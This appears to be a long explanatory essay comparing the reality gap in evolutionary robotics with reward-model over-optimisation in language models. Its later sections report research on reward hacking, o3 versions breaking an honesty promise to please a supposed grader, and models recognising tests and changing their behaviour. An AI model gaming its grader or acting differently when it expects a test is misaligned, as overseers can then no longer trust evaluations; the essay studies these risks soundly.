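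Modules can't correct an error in the sensor they depend on. One of the five tasks was to form a connected network covering as much ground as possible, which requires each robot to judge its distance from its neighbours. All three module-based designs in the second experiment, including Chocolate, performed noticeably differently on the robots than in simulation. Francesca and colleagues suspect the cause is the sensor board that measures these distances, which is imprecise and sensitive to battery level and light. In the first experiment, EvoStick, but not Vanilla, was one of the two best methods on this task.

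### Leaving the motors to a ready-made controller

Another way to restrict evolution is to give it less direct control of the hardware. In *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics*, Scheper and de Croon (2017) evolved two controllers for three small quadrotors that had to form a triangle with sides of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3 metres. One controller set the rotor speeds and had to keep the aircraft level as well as steer it. The other only chose a velocity, and a conventional feedback controller adjusted the rotors to achieve it.

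In 250 simulated flights, the rotor-level controller succeeded 79% of the time and the velocity-level one 84%, so simulation gave little reason to prefer either. On the real aircraft, the rotor-level controller quickly lost stability and exceeded the permitted tilt of 20 degrees. The researchers could not easily tell why. The velocity-level controller formed the triangle with an average error of 3.4 cm, although air pushed down by the rotors disturbed aircraft that flew close together.

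Much of this is due to the feedback controller, which continually measures the aircraft's actual velocity and corrects it, so an error in the simulated rotors matters less. The real aircraft still overshot and oscillated, unlike the simulated ones. Scheper and de Croon added similar behaviour to the simulation, using twelve combinations of response speed and damping. The same evolved controller succeeded in at least 85% of flights in eleven of them, but failed completely in the twelfth, where the response was slowest and least damped.

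The restriction also made the search faster. The velocity-level controller took about half an hour to evolve, compared with 18 hours for the other, because its simulator could leave out the fast movements of the rotors.

Evolution still produced a controller that relied, in a way nobody had planned, on the other two aircraft running the same program and moving to meet it. When the researchers held two aircraft fixed in an unfamiliar orientation in simulation, the third settled in places that did not complete the triangle. This did no harm in the flight tests, because the real aircraft all ran the same program.

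Scheper and de Croon tested one evolved controller of each kind and give no success rate for the real flights. They think rotor-level control might still transfer with a better model or a network with memory.

Similar restrictions are common in robot learning today. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, several studies of robot arms found that policies transferred better when they commanded joint velocities. Some systems also keep vision and motor control in separate modules. Regularisation, a milder approach, leaves every action available but penalises large commands or abrupt changes between commands. This discourages the violent movements that simulators often get wrong, although a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

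### Good solutions outside the limits

Any restriction may exclude good solutions along with bad ones. If a quadrotor's controller can only request velocities up to half a metre a second, evolution can't find a fast manoeuvre, even one that would work perfectly on the real aircraft. Scheper and de Croon acknowledge this problem and say that nobody yet knows how to choose the right level of control.

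*Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots* describes a mission that may have exceeded such limits. A beacon indicated which of two spots the robots should gather on, but they split evenly between the two regardless of the signal. One suspected reason is that none of the controllers, modular or neural, had any memory.

Adding memory or a seventh behaviour gives evolution more to work with, but possibly also more simulator errors to exploit. The experiments so far compare only a few fixed designs, so they can't show how much restriction works best. A better test would start with Chocolate's modules and loosen the restrictions step by step, measuring performance on the robots each time. The best level of restriction would probably differ from task to task, since it depends on which behaviours the simulator models well.

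### A second simulator in place of the robot

All these comparisons needed a lot of work with physical robots. Antoine Ligot and Mauro Birattari, two of the Brussels researchers, asked whether a second simulator, which they call a pseudo-reality, could expose the same failures. The designer evolves a controller in only the first simulator and then tests it in the second.

*On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018) challenges a common explanation of the reality gap, that controllers fail because the real world is more complex than a simulation. Its two simulators, A and B, were the same program with different amounts of noise, so B contained no physical effect that was missing from A. In A, the noise setting was 0.05 for both the wheels and the light sensors. In B, it was 0.15 for the wheels and 0.90 for the light sensors, and robots failed slightly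 more often to locate their neighbours.

Controllers designed in model A still lost performance in model B, and the ranking of the methods could also reverse between the two. Francesca and colleagues had earlier seen EvoStick beat Vanilla in simulation and lose to it on real robots. Ligot and Birattari chose B by trial and error to reproduce that result, so the reversal was expected, but it shows that a difference between two models is enough to cause one.

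In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari then drew many versions of B at random from a range of noise levels around A, instead of choosing B by hand. The results were similar.

A harder question is whether pseudo-reality can predict what will happen on a robot. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, collected 1,021 controllers that had already run on real e-pucks in seven earlier studies. They compared the real scores with predictions from A, from B and from a randomly chosen version. They also checked how often each could tell which of two controllers would do better on the robots:

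| Simulator used for the prediction | Typical error, as a share of the real score | Right about the better of two controllers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, used for the design | 100% | 47% |
| B, chosen by hand | 51% | 54% |
| One version chosen at random | 64% | 51% |

Simulator A, in which the controllers had evolved, was no better than a coin toss for choosing between them. This doesn't show that A couldn't distinguish a good controller from a hopeless one, because most of these controllers had won a search in A that had already removed those with low scores.

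Overall, B was only slightly better than A at choosing between two controllers. When the controllers came from different families, such as an evolved network and a set of modules, B picked the better one 67% of the time and A 51%. When both came from the same family, neither did better than chance. A pseudo-reality can therefore help show which family of methods transfers better, but not which of several evolved networks to put on a robot.

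Controllers designed in B did not transfer consistently better than those designed in A, which suggests that B is not simply more realistic. Ligot and Birattari compared the two on two missions. Evolved networks lost 81% of their simulated performance on the robots when they were designed in A and 86% when they were designed in B, while Chocolate's controllers lost 29% and 25%. B was useful as a test because no controllers had been designed to suit it, and it lost that advantage once the search used it.

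Pseudo-reality is therefore best used as a first filter. It can reject a fragile design before it is tested on a robot, or stop an evolutionary run when performance in the second simulator starts to fall. It can't reveal an error that both simulators share. Friction was the suspected cause of the clustering in the 2021 comparison, but simulators A and B differ only in sensor and wheel noise, so a controller that relied on sliding along walls could do well in both.

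Some later work has used pseudo-reality instead of robots. *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots* compares six methods partly in pseudo-reality, and *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* runs each controller ten times in it. This is a reasonable way to test early ideas, but it provides only provisional evidence about real robots. Ligot and Birattari themselves expect that simulated predictions will never replace physical experiments.

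### How researchers measure the gap now

Aljalbout and colleagues list several current measures of the gap, of which the sim-to-real correlation coefficient is closest to the swarm results. A researcher runs several controllers both in simulation and on the robot and calculates how strongly the two sets of scores rise and fall together. If *xᵢ* is the simulated score of controller *i*, *yᵢ* is its real score, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages, then

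correlation = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²)

A value near 1 means that improvements in simulation usually carry over to the robot. A value near 0 means that each change needs a physical test, which removes much of the point of simulating. A uniform drop in performance doesn't lower the correlation, however. If three controllers succeed 80%, 85% and 90% of the time in simulation but 30%, 35% and 40% on the robot, the correlation is still 1.

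Another measure, the offline replay error, needs only recordings. The researcher feeds the commands from a real run into the simulator and averages the squared distance between the simulated and recorded movement. This is safe and takes few resources, but it tests the simulator only on recorded behaviour.

The most common measure is the success rate on the real robot, which resembles Jakobi's later test. It is easy to understand but doesn't show why a controller failed. Two controllers that each succeed 80% of the time may differ a lot in how dangerous their failures are.

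Comparing success rates in simulation and reality also requires the simulator to recognise success correctly. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that inserts a part into a fixture. The simulator may count the attempt as successful because the part reached the right depth, even though it would not stay in place in a real fixture. More accurate physics won't help if the simulator checks only depth, so the designers have to compare the attempts it counts as successful with physical results.

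### The methods in one table

This table lists one well-documented physical experiment for each main method. The trials column counts only the trials used to design or choose a controller in each run, and excludes sensor measurements and final tests.

| Method | Exploit addressed | Robots and tasks | Runs | Physical trials | Result in reality | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
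| Realistic noise (Jakobi and colleagues) | Perfectly repeatable movement | Khepera; avoiding obstacles, seeking light | 10 | None | Match with simulation 7.9 out of 10, against 5.9 without noise | Controllers can rely on the noise itself |
| Minimal simulation (Jakobi) | Anything outside the base set | Khepera in a T-maze; gantry robot finding a triangle | One controller tested on each | None | 60 of 60 and 195 of 200 trials | Only 3 of 10 runs worked in a later reconstruction |
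| Domain randomisation with random joint torques (Cha and colleagues) | Errors in the forces at the joints | Humanoid; walking | Several controllers | None | Walked without further training | Doesn't cover faulty sensor readings |
| Transferability approach (Koos, Mouret and Doncieux) | Behaviours that the simulator models badly | e-puck in a T-maze | 10 | About 6 | 10 of 10 runs | Misses good behaviours that the simulator gets wrong |
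| Simulator correction (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson) | Wrong model of the body | Four-legged robot; inferring its body, then walking | 30 | 16 | Right body plan in 13 runs; the chosen model produced forward gaits | Can't correct effects missing from the equations |
| Evolution on the robot (Nygaard and colleagues) | All simulator errors | Four-legged robot; walking | 6 | 64 | Speeds within about 3% when retested | Fast gaits lost over a third of their speed with weaker motors |
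| Filtering evolved bodies (Kriegman and colleagues) | Lucky muscle timing and shapes that can't last | Frog-cell machines; moving across a dish | 100, with one design built | None after the simulator was corrected | Six copies moved in the predicted direction | The other 99 designs remain untested |
| Behavioural repertoire (Cully and colleagues) | A single winner that relies on an error | Six-legged robot; walking, with and without damage | 240 | Median of 3 undamaged, 8 damaged | 0.32 m/s undamaged, against 0.24 for a hand-designed gait | The repertoire may hold nothing suitable |
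| Ready-made behaviours (Hasselmann and colleagues) | Finely tuned movements | 20 e-pucks; five missions | 50 | None | Significantly better than nine evolutionary methods | Modules can rely on a badly simulated sensor |
| Ready-made motor control (Scheper and de Croon) | Errors in the simulated rotors | Three quadrotors; forming a triangle | One controller of each kind tested | None | Average error of 3.4 cm; the rotor-level version lost stability | May exclude better ways of flying |

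The table can't be used to rank the methods, because a mark out of ten, a success rate in a maze and a speed in metres per second have no common scale. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so a perfect record on a Khepera robot may be less impressive than a moderate one on a damaged six-legged robot.

Nearly every result also comes from the people who developed the method, who know how to set it up and usually choose the task. Minimal simulation did poorly in the T-maze comparison, which suggests how much this can matter. The Brussels researchers reduced the problem by letting other people set the tasks, running the trials in random order and scoring them automatically. But Chocolate was their own method, and they had written its modules for the same robot and a similar arena.

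Francesca and Birattari complained in *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* that studies introducing a new method rarely compare it with earlier ones. Later swarm studies did make such comparisons, but only between methods that work entirely in simulation. According to Hasselmann and colleagues, nobody had yet applied the transferability approach to a swarm. A fair comparison would have to give every method the same number of physical trials, including those that normally use none.

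## What does this work show about optimising against any imperfect model?

A robot simulator is one example of a model that stands in for what somebody wants, and an optimiser searches for a high score from that model. Where the model is wrong, the score can rise while the real result gets worse. This can also happen outside robotics. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) evolved a computer game player inside a neural network that imitated the game, and early players survived by doing things that are impossible in the real game.

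### Fireballs that go out by themselves

In the game, based on *Doom*, monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs that the player has to avoid. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. They trained one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The second network could then replace the game, and they used CMA-ES to evolve a 1,088-weight controller entirely in this simulated version.

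In some games in early experiments, the controller moved in ways that kept the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move to put it out. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the story, notes that the real game has no such effect. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the cheating. The controller reached situations that the random games hadn't covered, where the predictions were wrong. It also received the predicting network's internal state as input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. Robot controllers usually get only simulated sensor readings, so they have less direct access to the simulator's workings.

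The remedy was randomness. The network predicts a range of possible next moments, and the program draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Ha and Schmidhuber evolved controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 real games each:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
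| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random averages 210, so evolution at the two lowest temperatures produced controllers no better than random play. The controller from the lowest temperature scored 91% lower in the real game than in the learned one, whereas the simulated quadruped gaits of Mouret and colleagues covered 68% less distance on the robot. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the learned one.

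The top row probably shows an ordinary inaccuracy that makes the task too easy, although it looks like the worst case of cheating. At a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never shot, whatever the controller did. Nearly every controller therefore got the maximum score, so selection had little basis for favouring one over another. The scores alone aren't enough to tell this kind of inaccuracy from an exploit.

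Khepera controllers evolved with doubled noise transferred less well than those evolved with realistic noise. Here, the best result came from slightly more randomness than the network had learned, which corresponds to a temperature of 1.00. One likely reason for the difference is that random fireballs only make survival harder, so a controller can't come to rely on them, whereas the Khepera light-seeker needed the extra noise to move forward.

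Scores in the learned game fall steadily as the temperature rises, so they could not be used to identify 1.15 as the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber could find it only by playing the real game, which was easy because that game is also a program.

### When a wrong model misleads

A model can be wrong without misleading an optimiser. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a model that adds the same constant to every score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so the highest-scoring candidate is still the best one.

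*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which cites the 1995 Khepera experiments as an early example of the problem, bases a definition on ranking. Let *J*(π) be the real average score of a controller π, and *Ĵ*(π) its average score in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two controllers π and π′ for which

*J*(π) > *J*(π′) and *Ĵ*(π′) > *Ĵ*(π)

The simulator that didn't model foot slip is exploitable in this sense. It predicted that the robot would travel 32 m with a gait of four steps a second and 20 m with one of 2.5, but the real robot travelled 8 m and 12.5 m respectively.

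The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the set of possible controllers includes every small variation on at least one of them. The only exceptions are models that rank all the controllers correctly and cases where every controller gets the same score. The same holds for reward hacking, where the model of the world is right but the reward is wrong. If there are finitely many controllers, a wrong but safe reward nearly always exists, but there is no such guarantee for a wrong model of the world.

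A model is exploitable if it ranks just one pair of controllers in the wrong order, even if the two are almost equally good and no search would pick either. The theorem therefore shows that imperfect models can nearly always mislead, but not how much an optimiser will lose.

Optimising against an imperfect model sometimes loses very little. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans a short way ahead in a learned model, makes one move and then plans again. On the task of swinging up a simulated two-part pendulum, its predicted and actual scores differed only slightly over three training runs with ten test episodes each. Short plans give errors less time to build up, and replanning corrects some of them. An evolved gait that runs for ten seconds without sensor feedback has neither protection. *World Models* (2026), a survey with the same title as Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, lists short plans as a common remedy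 but still calls exploitation of model errors a central concern.

### Models of what people want

The model can also stand in for human judgement. To train a language model from human feedback, developers collect people's preferences between answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied what happens when this training goes too far. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they found that the reward model's score kept rising while the "ground truth" score peaked and then fell. The ground truth was another fixed reward model, used in place of human labels. Ligot and Birattari's pseudo-reality similarly used a second simulator in place of robots. Neither design can reveal errors that both of its models share.

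*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern where the reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In a run on medical questions, the rubric score and a separate "gold" score rose together for about 240 training steps. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the gap between them had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points, which puts the final gold score at about 28%. Most of this growth came from the rising rubric score, and the answers got only slightly worse. On science questions the gold score fell much further, dropping 22 points from its peak.

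The same problem arises in searches that don't change a network's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a search that altered the wording of a prompt. One change raised the measured quality of the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by making them copy the expected vocabulary, but the model became no more precise at its task of identifying defects.

### The robot remedies and their later counterparts

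The counterpart of randomised simulation is training on many different tasks or with a varying reward. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out part of the rubric at random, so that an answer can't rely on satisfying any one criterion. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a related method that averages several reward models to smooth out their individual errors. Like varying a simulator, averaging doesn't correct an error that all the versions share.

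The transferability approach corresponds to penalties for uncertainty. These are especially useful in offline reinforcement learning, where a controller trains on a fixed set of recordings. No physical trial can expose an exploit until training ends, so the optimiser has to avoid the parts of the model that the recordings don't support.

A short derivation shows why this can work. Suppose the model's score for each controller π is wrong by at most *e*(π), and the optimiser picks the controller π̂ with the highest value of *Ĵ*(π) − *e*(π). If π* is the controller that is really best, then

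*J*(π̂) ≥ *Ĵ*(π̂) − *e*(π̂) ≥ *Ĵ*(π*) − *e*(π*) ≥ *J*(π*) − 2*e*(π*)

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because π̂ has the highest penalised score. Suppose the best gait really covers 12 m, and the model's error for that gait is at most 1 m. The chosen gait then covers at least 10 m, however large the model's errors are for other gaits. Mouret and colleagues made much the same assumption, that a simulator has to be accurate only for some good behaviours.

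The guarantee fails if *e* is too small where the model is wrong. This can happen in practice because a learned model has to estimate its own errors and, as Singh found, can greatly underestimate them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes similar penalties for reward models, which lower an answer's score where the reward estimate is less trustworthy.

Another common safeguard limits how far training can move a language model from its starting point. The training program compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each answer, and reduces the reward by an amount that grows as they diverge. Like the restrictions on robot controllers, this penalty keeps the search among familiar behaviours but can also exclude good solutions.

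Correcting a simulator with measurements is like retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest doing the same for world models by playing the real game with the current controller, recording it, retraining the network and evolving the controller again. One round was enough for their simple tasks. For reward models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a study by Wolf and others in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the one before. *RENEW* (2026) proposes using preference judgements to repair a world model that a controller has exploited.

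Human checks of a trained system correspond to physical trials of a robot. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a high reward-model score is not enough, and recommends evaluating the finished system with human judgements that were not used in training, along with safety tests and prompts designed to make it fail. As with physical trials, these checks become less useful if developers use them repeatedly to choose between versions, because they then also favour versions that benefit from the checks' errors.

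### Exploits that work everywhere

As Jakobi recognised in 1997, randomising a simulator can't remove an exploit that works in every version. Similarly, training a language model on varied tasks may not stop it from learning to exploit the grader, the automated process that gives out the reward, because every task has one.

Selection doesn't depend on why a trait raises the score. Evolutionary biologists express this with the Price equation. If a trait itself doesn't change from parent to offspring, then

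change in average trait = covariance of score and trait ÷ average score

Suppose half of a population has a trait and averages 12 points, while the other half averages 8, and candidates reproduce in proportion to their scores. The covariance between having the trait and scoring well is 1 and the average score is 10, so the share with the trait rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. The result is the same whether the trait is a better gait or a way of exploiting the physics engine. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In an artificial test with known correlations, the equation tracked the spread of traits very closely. Traits that no output showed at the start could not spread, however well they would have scored.

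*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One trait that could spread this way is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and acting on it. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

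Part of the reason is how much practice each strategy gets. Suppose training allows 100,000 attempts, split evenly between tasks. With ten tasks, a trick that works on only one of them has at most 10,000 attempts in which to improve. With a thousand tasks, it has at most 100. A strategy that works on every task can improve through all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

*Physics of RL* works out the hypothesis in a simplified mathematical model. With enough different environments, reward-seeking came to dominate even when it started out rare. The model assumes that reward-seeking has an advantage in skill on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as direct skills do. It also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker, which the post describes as unrealistic. In the comments, one reader objected that the model leaves out the cost of learning an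 extra skill. Readers also pointed out that arithmetic generalises without being a form of reward-seeking. Variation favours whatever is general, including the skills developers want, as when Jakobi's varied corridors selected for a robot that could really find its way.

The best evidence that reward-seeking can increase during training comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents, which said either that the grader valued finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, or the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest:

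| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader valued finishing | Broke the promise when the grader valued honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 points early in one training run and 78 points later. This doesn't show that variety caused the increase, because Højmark and colleagues compared only different amounts of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. It is therefore unsettled whether such training generally produces reward-seeking.

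If a model does learn to anticipate its grader, more variation in training may not remove the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which correctly anticipates the grader gets the same reward as one that does what its developers intend, so training cannot penalise it. A robot designer who finds a flaw shared by every version of a simulator can fix it by changing the physics engine, but changing the grader doesn't solve the problem in the same way, because a model can also earn reward by anticipating the new grader.

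### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the robots' failures were easy to see. When a gait that carried a robot more than a metre in simulation barely moved it on the floor, anyone watching could tell within ten seconds, without knowing how walking works. A language model's answer, however, can be wrong without the person judging it noticing. If people miss the same errors as the reward model, they will confirm those errors when they give new feedback.

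The robot researchers also had a final test that didn't depend on their model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had to use a second reward model as their ground truth, and even ordinary human judgements are only evidence of what people want. The difference is smaller for tasks whose results someone can check. Running a program shows whether it crashes, although not whether it does everything its user needs.

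Even a perfect physical trial wouldn't reveal a badly chosen goal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* repeats the well-known example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its cameras. The robot would score just as well on a real floor, and the evolved towers that scored by falling over would probably score just as well in reality too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that any wrong world model can be rewritten as a wrong reward, but that some wrong rewards have no equivalent wrong world model. The reality gap is therefore only part of the problem of specifying what people want.

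The third difference is that a language model can work out that someone is testing it and change its behaviour for that reason. An evolved controller may behave differently on the robot than in simulation, but not because it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues show selected transcripts in which models identified the experiment as a test and chose what the user wanted because they expected graders to reward that choice. This is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. A Khepera that turned correctly in 60 test runs would very probably do so again in the same maze, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a system that behaves differently when it expects a test.

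Language models are easier to investigate in one respect, because they often write out their reasoning. Scheper and de Croon couldn't easily tell why their rotor-level controller failed. In tests for reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so reading the reasoning would have missed some of those actions.

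### How good a precedent is it?

The case for treating the reality gap as a precedent rests on a shared mechanism. Selection against an imperfect model produced exploits in robots with two adjustable numbers, in a game player with about a thousand such numbers, and in large language models. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models often learned to use loopholes in four kinds of training game without being told to. Jakobi saw no reason why his techniques could not work in more conventional engineering that needs fast simulations. His warning about shared flaws also applies directly to training that is varied but always uses the same grader.

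The argument against applying the robot remedies to other imperfect models is that they worked under favourable conditions. The controllers were small, the tasks were narrow, and researchers could usually tell at once whether a robot had succeeded, for example by reaching a lamp. A method's success rate in a T-maze is no evidence of how often a similar method would work on a language model.

The robot work helps explain how the failure arises in other fields, but it is a poor guide to how well the remedies will work there. If Koos and his colleagues had been unable to test in a real T-maze, they would have had good reason to choose the wrong controllers. Developers who rely on a reward model are closer to that position whenever they have no independent way to check the result.
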